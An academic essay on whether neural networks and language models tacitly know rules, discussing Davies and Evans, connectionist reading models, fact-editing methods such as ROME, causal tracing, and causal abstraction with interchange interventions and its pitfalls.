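Bullinaria reported another family of networks. The best of them correctly read every word in the 1989 training set and over 95 per cent of a standard set of invented words. The claim that no single network could read both exceptions and invented words was therefore false.

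### Why the coding of the letters mattered

The difference between the 1989 network and its successors bears directly on Davies's second premise. The 1989 network coded each letter together with its neighbours, so that LOG became the triples *LO, LOG and OG* (the asterisk marks the edge of the word) and GLAD became *GL, GLA, LAD and AD*. Both words contain an L, but they have no triple in common, so what the network learned about L in one word was of little use in the other. Plaut and colleagues call this the dispersion problem. Smolensky's coffee example shows the same dependence on context, but here the designers had built it into the input.

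The successors had one input unit for each letter or letter group (such as TH) in each part of the syllable. Every word beginning with B now activated the same unit, so in Davies's terms these inputs shared a syntactic property. The networks began to read invented words as well as people do after this change.

Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, draws on Davies's 1990 paper to make much the same point. Plaut and McClelland had attributed much of their network's success to its attractors, but Andrews thought the new coding might explain all of it. The 1995 result supports her, since the feedforward networks with the same coding but no attractors did about equally well. She also doubts that the small vocabulary explains the 1989 failure, because both the attractor network and a computer version of the dual-route theory succeeded with essentially the same training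 words.

Designers can supply the shared property in other ways. Plaut and colleagues trained a second kind of network on letters in fixed positions, but let it shift the word along whenever it got stuck, so that the difficult letters always appeared at the same units. It pronounced 95.3 per cent of the first list and 88.8 per cent of the mixed list by the rules, but only 60.5 per cent of the words invented from exceptions. Bullinaria's networks were developed from an earlier program, NETtalk, which reads through a window that moves along the word and centres on each letter in turn. All these designs let a network reuse what it has learned about a letter. This makes it more likely that the letter's pronunciation has a common cause across words, but doesn't guarantee it, because the hidden units between input and output may still process the letter differently in every word.

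### What the scores left open

The accuracy figures could not establish whether the successful networks knew letter-sound rules, partly because it is unclear which rules the correct answers conform to. OO most often sounds as it does in BOOT, so a rule for OO alone would give GROOK that vowel. But eleven of the twelve real words ending in -OOK have the vowel of TOOK, so a rule for the whole ending would give GROOK that vowel instead. When Plaut and colleagues accepted any pronunciation of an ending that occurs in some real word, people scored 95.9 per cent on invented words based on exception words, and the feedforward networks scored 97.7 per cent. A reader could get scores like these by using rules for single letters, using rules for whole endings or thinking of similar words. Dual-route theorists could also have accepted the scores by supposing that the network had divided itself into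 two routes during training.

Plaut and colleagues tested that last possibility by removing the hidden units one at a time. If the network were divided in this way, some units would matter for exceptions and others for invented words. Instead, units that mattered for many of the 48 exceptions also tended to matter for many of the 48 invented words, with a correlation of 0.40. Plaut and McClelland found a correlation of 0.43 in the attractor network. This is evidence against two separate routes, and so against a rogue account with two separate systems, but it does not support a common cause behind each rule, because we cannot tell from the number of exceptions and invented words a unit affects whether it matters for all the words that begin with B.

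Two further analyses of the attractor network come closer. In one, Plaut and McClelland gradually turned down the input for part of a word until part of the pronunciation went wrong. In regular words, the pronunciation of the first consonants depended only on how those consonants were spelled, while the vowel and the ending affected each other's pronunciation very slightly. In exceptions such as PINT, the vowel's pronunciation depended on the whole word.

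The other analysis compared what a group of letters adds to the pattern over the hidden units when it stands alone with what it adds inside a word. The two contributions had an average correlation of 0.78 for the first consonants of regular words and 0.73 for those of exceptions. The correlation would be 1 if the pattern never shifted. Davies's third premise is therefore true of this network's hidden units, though the shift is moderate, and false of its inputs. The network still pronounced the first consonants of regular words independently of everything that came after them. A rule for initial B describes that part of its behaviour almost perfectly, but a rule for the vowel I fails for PINT.

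## Budding's argument that language models can have tacit knowledge

Davies thought that a network with distributed representations could not, strictly speaking, know a rule, because the inputs covered by the rule would share no syntactic property. Budding argues that requiring an identical shared property is too strict for language models. She replaces this requirement with a looser condition and keeps the rest of Davies's account. She finds preliminary evidence in experiments from 2022 that some models meet the revised conditions.

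### Three constraints, one of them relaxed

Budding illustrates the account with a toy network that has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". It receives prompts such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and completes them correctly. She takes three constraints from Davies:

- Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to represent something, as the words that go into and come out of a language model do by convention.
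- Causal systematicity requires one causal common factor for all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate.
- Syntactic structure requires the prompts about the Eiffel Tower to share a property that engages the right common factor.

Budding relaxes only the constraint of syntactic structure. In her version, it is enough for the model's embedding layer to place inputs with similar meanings close together. The numbers in an embedding can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, so two words are close if their numbers are similar. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and models trained on text give them similar embeddings.

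Budding thinks nearness between embeddings serves the same role as the identical property in Davies's account. The embedding layer groups inputs by meaning, which lets the network recognise inputs of the same kind. The later layers then receive similar inputs, so they tend to process them along similar pathways. Budding admits that confirming the pathways are identical is difficult, and she relies on indirect evidence from model-editing experiments.

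She also describes a word's embedding as containing information about its context, which isn't true of the first layer in GPT models, where a token's embedding depends at most on the token and its position. "Coffee" starts with the same numbers after "a cup of" as after "a can of", so for a repeated word the inputs come close to meeting even Davies's strict condition. But a model often has to recognise something longer than a token. The name "Space Needle" takes up three tokens, and a state that stands for the tower can arise only in later layers, after attention has combined them. Context shifts the pattern in those layers, so Budding's argument also depends on these later states being close together.

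In *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, Lam (2022) had already brought tacit knowledge into the debate about explaining AI. Lam argues that every explanation of a system's behaviour expresses a rule, and that we can take the system to know the rule tacitly if we can locate that rule inside it. Many methods of explanation do not attempt this. LIME varies an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results, which shows at most which rule the system conforms to around that input. Lam concludes that only methods like those of Chris Olah, who studies what the parts of a network respond to, can establish tacit knowledge. Budding replies that Lam doesn't show that any network has it. Lam's emphasis on location also goes beyond Davies, who allowed a common factor to be scattered over a whole brain.

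### Editing facts in GPT models

Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where two language models store facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, are small by current standards, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

To find the states that matter, they used a method called causal tracing:

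1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its inner states.
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one inner state to its value from the first run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

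The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the multilayer perceptrons had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that perceptrons in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and output memorized facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

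They tested this by changing weights. Their method, ROME (short for rank-one model editing), treats one matrix of weights *W* in a perceptron as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the pattern of activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is *Wk*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a new value that makes the model answer "Paris". Because the key varies with the preceding text, Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 random openings to get *k\**. They found the new value, *v\**, by a search. The edited matrix is then:

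> Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

*C* summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. When the key is *k\**, the added term makes up exactly the difference between the old value and the new one, so the memory returns *v\**. For any other key *k*, the value changes by that same difference multiplied by

> s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This number is 1 for *k\** itself, close to 1 for very similar keys, and near 0 for largely unrelated ones. A prompt whose key has an *s* of 0.9 receives 90 per cent of the change.

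Meng and colleagues tried the method on thousands of false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The first two columns of scores below give the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model still assigned a higher probability to the old answer for similar subjects, for which that answer is true. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training on the false statement.

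| Model | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning shows why success on paraphrases isn't enough. After fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new answer in almost every wording, but it also gave that answer for most similar subjects. ROME largely avoided this. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine.

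Budding argues that this is what we should expect if the edit changes a causal common factor, because all the prompts that depend on the factor would change together and the others would stay the same. She notes that a perfectly systematic network would score 100 per cent on both paraphrases and similar subjects. That standard is too high for similar subjects, because the unedited models didn't reach it either, and ROME lowered their scores by only 2.7 and 4.1 points. The paraphrase scores are less impressive than they look, because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, its probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statements but by 62.7 on the paraphrases.

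### Does nearness guarantee a shared cause?

Words with different meanings can be close together in embedding space. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, but a model that treated them alike would make many mistakes. A mechanism that picks out the prompts about the Eiffel Tower needs a boundary as well as a cluster, and the boundary can fall between two neighbouring points. A unit that responds only above some threshold may respond to one of them and not the other. Budding does not specify how close two inputs have to be.

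There is also evidence that different wordings of one fact can depend on different parts of a model. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, used three methods to find the neurons (single perceptron units) that contributed most to a model's answer for each of several wordings of a fact. They counted how many of a fact's neurons were found for more than one wording. In a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, all three methods put 77 per cent of the facts below the researchers' threshold for consistency, compared with 42 per cent in the older GPT-2. For the facts below the threshold in Llama 3, only about 3 per cent of the neurons were found for more than one wording.

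Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons for one wording, which is close to Evans's test of loss. If the wordings have a common cause, the model should lose them together. In Llama 3, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for the consistent facts and 0.04 for the inconsistent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for the inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also made the model much worse at unrelated questions and at predicting ordinary text.

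This does not refute Budding. The method is crude, since the erasures often failed even on the wording they targeted, and single neurons are a poor unit to count in a network with distributed representations. Two groups of neurons might have nearly the same combined effect on the next layer. But the groups may also be real alternatives. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work in which separate groups of neurons could each express the same fact independently. If a model uses different groups for different wordings, it has two causes where Davies requires one, however close together the prompts are.

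Nearness therefore makes a shared cause more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and Budding may not need a guarantee. Davies used the shared property to argue that certain networks could have no common factor. So if an experiment finds a common factor in a language model, the inputs must have something in common that engages it, even if nobody can say what. Budding could drop the claim about embeddings and base her argument on the editing experiments alone.

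### Does the edit find a common factor or put one in?

The experiments would then have to show that the model had a common factor before anyone edited it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by rewriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates that fact.

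Tracing did not predict where edits would work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Edits achieved over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer the researchers tried except the last, although tracing located many of the facts in other layers. The result also held when they scored the edits on paraphrases. Even when they erased facts instead of replacing them, tracing barely helped them choose the layer.

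Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered from other layers. Budding discusses their result and concludes that tracing may not reliably locate the common factor, which may extend over several layers. Their result also raises a problem for her use of the paraphrase scores. If an edit spreads to paraphrases even from a layer that did not hold the old fact, the spread is not evidence that the old fact had a single cause.

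The formula for ROME shows how this can happen. The edit adds a term to the matrix, and that term affects every prompt whose key resembles *k\**, whether or not the old answer came from this matrix. Prompts that use the same name tend to have similar keys, and Hase and colleagues point out that the test paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject. The original weights remain part of the edited matrix. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the added term leaves a pattern that researchers can use to identify the edited layer.

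Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit can change a model's answer without changing what originally caused it. Suppose a perceptron can influence the answer through some pattern in its output, but this pattern is normally the same whichever landmark the prompt is about. The pathway is dormant because it does not help distinguish Seattle from Paris. A rank-one edit can activate the pathway by making the pattern depend on the subject's name. The model then gives the new answer as if the edit had rewritten the fact, even if the fact was never in those weights.

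Budding's November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, provides a standard for judging such cases. She draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it affects the second variable only through the first. Budding uses this idea to set criteria for finding common factors and then assesses two methods of intervening on language models. She concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of these methods identifies tacit knowledge.

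By Woodward's standard, an edit that opens a dormant pathway is not a surgical intervention on the old common factor, because it changes the answer by another route. But if the new entry spreads to other wordings, the unedited model must already have produced similar keys for them and had later layers that could turn the new value into an answer. Such an edit would then show that the different wordings pass through a common point in the model, but not that the model stores the fact there.

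Causal tracing, by contrast, identifies existing causes, because it restores the model's own states rather than installing new ones. But Meng and colleagues traced each fact with a single prompt and then averaged over many facts, so their results don't show that the same state underlies the model's answers to different wordings of one fact. An interchange intervention could test this better by taking the state the model produced for one wording and inserting it while the model processes another.

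### Is a fact with its paraphrases a rule?

If a later experiment found one existing cause behind the model's answers to every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is, the model would be causally systematic relative to that pattern. Davies defined systematicity relative to a pattern, so Budding could then fairly claim that the model meets his criterion. She openly uses the word "rule" broadly enough to include representations of single facts.

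But Evans wanted to distinguish a speaker who has an axiom for each word from one who has an axiom for each sentence, and paraphrases cannot separate the two. Suppose the phrasebook learner's book gives three spellings of every sentence, and she has one memory for each group of three. If she revises her memory of 'Fa', her understanding of all three spellings changes and her understanding of 'Ga' stays the same. She would score perfectly on both of Meng and colleagues' measures, but the list theory would still be the one true of her.

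This difference does not appear in Budding's toy network because the network outputs only each landmark's location. In that network, a common factor for the Eiffel Tower is the same thing as a common factor for the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. A language model can also answer questions about who built the tower and how tall it is. The counterpart of Evans's axiom for a name is a state that contributes to all these answers. ROME is poorly suited to finding such a state because it is designed to change one fact about a subject, and its search for the new value penalizes changes in how the model classifies the subject.

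Researchers also can't tell a stored fact from a grammatical rule by the layer of the neurons they associate with it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied one of the usual methods for finding fact neurons to grammatical patterns in the language model BERT, including the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. Most of the neurons it found were in the same top layers as those for facts.

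Budding also describes a more demanding test in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview with Cursor, her university's news site. She imagines editing a model so that it places Paris in Italy, and then asking it about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. This test is much closer to Evans and Davies's approach. The conclusion that the Louvre is in Italy follows from two premises, that it is in Paris and that Paris is in Italy. The same conclusion about the Eiffel Tower also relies on the second premise. If the model's answers have causes that mirror these derivations, one change to what it has stored about Paris should alter both answers.

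Edited models often fail tests of this kind. Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. Cohen and colleagues later built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure whether the consequences of an edit follow. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects, made with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and with the newer methods AlphaEdit and SUIT. The examples in the table suppose that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, except in the first row, which uses a family relation. A score of 1 is perfect.

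| What should follow from the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (if Ann is Bob's sister, Bob is Ann's brother) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Combination with a fact about the new answer (which country is the tower in?) | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Combination through a description of the subject (where is the tower that Eiffel's company built?) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
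| The same fact under another name for the subject | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the two newer methods, an edit carries over perfectly to another name for the subject but not at all to a description of it. There are reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to make edits whose consequences follow, points out that a model can answer some benchmark questions correctly by copying from the edited fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same benchmark on models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. It averaged scores only over successful edits, so the scores for different models come from different sets of edits, and the paper draws no strong conclusion about related knowledge.

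Poor scores could mean that the unedited model never derived these answers from shared parts. It may have learned separately that the Louvre is in France, in which case an edit to what it stores about Paris need not change that answer. But the edits may also be at fault. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that change the weights score below 50 per cent on the benchmark, and that methods that supply the new fact in the prompt do better. So models can draw at least some of the consequences of a fact when they read it. An edit to the weights may store the fact where the processes that draw those consequences cannot use it.

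## How to test for a shared cause, and whether the test singles out one set of rules

Editing a network puts something new into it, so a better test of Davies's criterion uses states that the network produces by itself. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter takes an internal state from one run of the network, inserts it into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed set of rules predicts. But a network can pass this test for rules it doesn't use, unless the experimenter accepts some restrictions.

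### From the mirror constraint to causal abstraction

The theory behind these experiments is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple procedure faithfully describes a complicated system such as a neural network. They describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that sets its value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the units' activations. In a procedure for reading letter strings, they might be the three letters, the three sounds and the finished pronunciation.

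An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns a separate group of units to each variable of the procedure, and specifies which activations of that group count as which value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. The procedure is an abstraction of the network under this map if the following holds for every intervention *i* that the map covers:

> τ(Solve(L*ᵢ*)) = Solve(H*_ω(i)_*)

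L is the network, H is the procedure, and Solve gives the final values of all the variables in a model. τ translates the network's activations into values of the procedure's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into the matching change to the procedure. Changing the network and then translating the resulting activations must give the same values as translating the change and making it in the procedure.

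A network with distributed representations can't be expected to encode each variable in a separate group of units. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two units encode two values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each unit carries a mixture of both values, but rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates them. An alignment map may therefore first transform the activations with an invertible function, such as a rotation, and then assign groups of the new coordinates to the variables. In practice, researchers usually learn the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until swaps change the network's output as the procedure predicts.

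The table compares this with Davies's mirror constraint.

| | Mirror constraint | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What one tests | A theory, with its axioms and derivations | A procedure, with its variables and their dependence on one another |
| What the system needs | One causal common factor wherever derivations share an axiom | One group of units or coordinates for each variable, the same for every input |
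| Order of the steps | Left open | Has to follow the procedure |
| Degree of match | All or nothing | Exact, or approximate with a score |
| Meaning | Inputs and outputs have to represent something | No requirement |

The difference over order matters little, because an experimenter can write a procedure that computes the three sounds in parallel. The comparison with Davies depends on the fixed groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a procedure and a network can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable.

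A more important difference is that the axiom "Initial B sounds /b/" is one line of the function that takes the first letter to the first sound, not a variable. A swap tests whether information about the first letter passes through one place on its way to the output. The swap would still work if twenty-five separate memories, one for each string beginning with B, all wrote /b/ to that place. The experimenter should therefore repeat the swap at points closer to the input to see how far back the common factor goes.

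### Swapping first letters

Suppose somebody has trained a network to pronounce Davies's 125 letter strings, and has an alignment map that picks out a state for the first letter. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the network on 'DEN' and record its first-letter state.
2. Run it on 'BAM', but replace the first-letter state with the one from 'DEN' and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the network finish, and note what it pronounces.

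If the network uses the fifteen rules, as Syst does, it should pronounce 'DAM', which was not the input in either run. Geiger and colleagues call 'BAM' the base and 'DEN' the source. Their score for a set of swaps, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion in which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts.

The score needs a baseline. Of the 125 × 125 = 15,625 ordered pairs of base and source, 3,125 have strings that begin with the same letter. The procedure predicts no change in pronunciation for these pairs, so a swap that does nothing scores 20 per cent. A swap that carries over the whole string, turning 'BAM' into 'DEN', is right only when the last two letters already match, which happens in 625 pairs, or 4 per cent. If the supposed first-letter state also carries the vowel, the swap turns 'BAM' into 'DEM' and is right only when the vowels already match, which again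 gives 20 per cent.

Leaving out the pairs with the same first letter gives a more informative score. A network that scores 60 per cent over all pairs may have got only half of the remaining 12,500 right. If the failures all involve strings with the vowel E, the network may handle initial consonants before E separately, and then no single factor would correspond to the rule for initial B.

### Why decoding is not enough

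It is easier to train a probe to read the first letter from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Millière and Buckner call such evidence merely correlational because the network may not use the information.

Imagine a network built like List, the reader who memorised every string. It has 125 memory units, and each string turns on its own unit. A probe can detect an initial B perfectly by adding up the activations of the 25 units for strings that begin with B. But nothing in the network corresponds to initial B. It has only 25 separate memories, which the experimenter chose to add together.

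In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an even simpler case, a copy of a language model with one added neuron. The neuron's activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, yet a probe can read the subject's gender off the neuron without error.

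In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an inner state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. Probes test only the first condition, but a swap can test the other two. When the first-letter state from 'DEN' replaces the one from 'BAM', it represents D although the input's first letter is B. If the network then pronounces 'DAM', it has used the incorrect information. This partly answers Searle's question about what makes an inner state a representation.

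### Alignment maps that fit anything

The experimenter also chooses the alignment map, and some maps let a network pass the test without using the rules being tested. Suppose that in the network built like List, the most active memory unit alone determines the pronunciation. A map could describe the state "the unit for 'BAM' is on" as the triple B, A, M. Replacing the first item with the one from 'DEN' gives D, A, M, which the map translates back into "the unit for 'DAM' is on", and the network pronounces 'DAM'. This works for all 15,625 pairs, so List gets a perfect score on the test for Syst's rules. The map supplies those rules, because it contains a table of all the strings and their letters.

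In an earlier paper, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is a general problem. If alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, then any procedure for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct.
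- For every output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to have places for the procedure's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The paper describes these assumptions as reasonable for ordinary networks, although the third can fail in theory. Its experiments suggest that the last one hardly matters in practice.

The first experiment used a small network with three layers of 16 units. It received four items and had to answer "yes" if the first two and the last two were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The natural procedure compares each pair and then compares the results. With rotations as alignment maps, the score for this procedure fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons take place earlier. With more flexible maps, which were small neural networks, the score was close to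 perfect in every layer and so no longer indicated where the comparisons take place. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on a network that still had random weights, though the task has only two possible answers.

The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read short texts about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed procedure has one inner variable, which records whether the names recur in the same or reverse order. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the procedure with models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the models had random weights. The largest model began to get the answers right around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers aligned the procedure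 with it almost perfectly from the start of training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

So if any map is allowed, Quine's problem arises inside the network too, because the inner causes do not support either of two equivalent rule sets over the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and Searle against naive accounts of what it is for a physical system to run a program. If the system's states can be paired with the program's states in any way, almost any system runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered that the pairing must also match what would happen if the states were different. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to dismiss because their maps meet this requirement.

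### Two procedures in one small network

Even maps that are not outlandish can cause trouble, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. One can work this out as "at least one is on, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could use. The network is small enough for a computer to check the candidates one by one.

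They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers with everything else deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second direction, they started from two procedures and used interchange interventions to test which groups of units could stand for the procedures' inner variables. They found 159 assignments of units to variables with a perfect score, including some for each procedure.

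Larger networks allowed more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

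These figures overstate the difficulty for Evans and Davies. Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations, but we can say that a speaker tacitly knows the twenty axioms without saying where that knowledge is located. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats it as normal for a network and a procedure to have more than one alignment map between them. The 85 circuits also show only which parts could do the job by themselves, and some of those parts may contribute little in the intact network.

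Most importantly, two different procedures passed the same interventions. However, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, ignoring the random noise that the researchers added, so there are only sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. These give two procedures far fewer chances to produce different results than the 15,625 pairs of letter strings do.

Several papers from 2026 examine whether real language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same result, and a small difference doesn't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the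 alternatives.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, the reverse of what the reasoning above might suggest. Non-uniqueness does occur, but its extent depends on the case, and an experimenter can measure it.

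### Limiting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations or other linear functions. This is more than a convenience, because if a simple function can pick out the first letter from a layer's activations, the next layer can probably do so too. List's memory units, by contrast, would need an elaborate table that the network doesn't contain. The restriction also fits Davies's idea that a state's own physical properties must engage the mechanism that responds to it.

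A linear map can still make List appear to have Syst's rules. Suppose every memory unit now drives three output units directly, one for each sound in its string. A rotation can give each first letter its own coordinate, based on the sum of the 25 units for that letter. Replacing the values of these coordinates for 'BAM' with those for 'DEN' subtracts 0.04 from each of the 25 units for strings beginning with B and adds 0.04 to each of the 25 units for strings beginning with D. The unit for 'BAM' falls from 1 to 0.96, and the other 24 units for B fall from 0 to −0.04. The total reaching the output for /b/ is therefore 0.96 − (24 × 0.04) = 0, and the total reaching the output for /d/ is 25 × 0.04 = 1. The changes cancel out for the vowel and the last consonant. The network pronounces 'DAM', as it would if it had a rule for first letters.

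The trick is detectable because the swap turns fifty memory units slightly up or down, while in normal reading only one unit is ever on. If the most active unit alone decided the pronunciation, as in the earlier version, the same swap would leave 'BAM' unchanged.

This happens in real models too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter's group looked in a Pythia model for a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, and the resulting swaps strongly affected the verb. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that changes the number of the verb. Sutter's group calls the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever two such directions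 are present and the inputs are separated well enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also suggest ways to detect parasites. One is to move the inner state to many points and record the output at each. For ordinary agreement in number, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic case, the direction that separated the subjects was at right angles to the one that changed the verb. Another way is to delete the supposed state. When they deleted a candidate state for carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy at two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but it is a strong reason to doubt that the model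 was using the state.

Allowing only linear maps may also be too strict. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's size, so no rotation can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but one may exist.

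### Held-out cases, simplicity and standards of explanation

A better safeguard is to test the map on cases not used to fit it, which resembles Evans's evidence from learning. Suppose an experimenter fits a map to 100 of the letter strings and then tries swaps with the other 25. If the network uses Syst's rules, the first-letter state for B is the same in old and new strings, so the map should also work for the new ones. In a network built like List, each new string turns on a unit that was off throughout the fitting. The swap should fail because the fitting data couldn't show which letter the map should assign to that unit.

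Testing a map on new cases works only if they differ enough from the cases used to fit it. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps did well on new texts, even in random networks, as long as the same names appeared in the fitting and test sets. The maps scored low on names that had not appeared during fitting. The parasitic rule about gender and verbs also passed on a held-out test set. A map can evidently pick up whatever the fitting and test cases have in common, so the experimenter has to vary everything irrelevant to the rule.

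Geiger, Harding and Icard centre their reply on generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every procedure that some map can fit to it, since the map lets us control the network in the way the procedure describes, but they deny that every such procedure explains much. A good explanation predicts what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning, and it is likely to do so only if the states it mentions are native to the way the system works. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which inner variables, found with linear maps, helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

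The minimal sense is clearly too weak for a claim of tacit knowledge, because List would then tacitly know Syst's rules and the phrasebook learner would tacitly know the twenty axioms. Evans and Davies already require something like the stronger standard, since their patterns of learning, loss and revision concern what happens when the system changes.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the possible explanations to one. They also doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more unit. We can reasonably test the simplest procedure first, but as with the twenty-axiom theory, its simplicity doesn't make it true.

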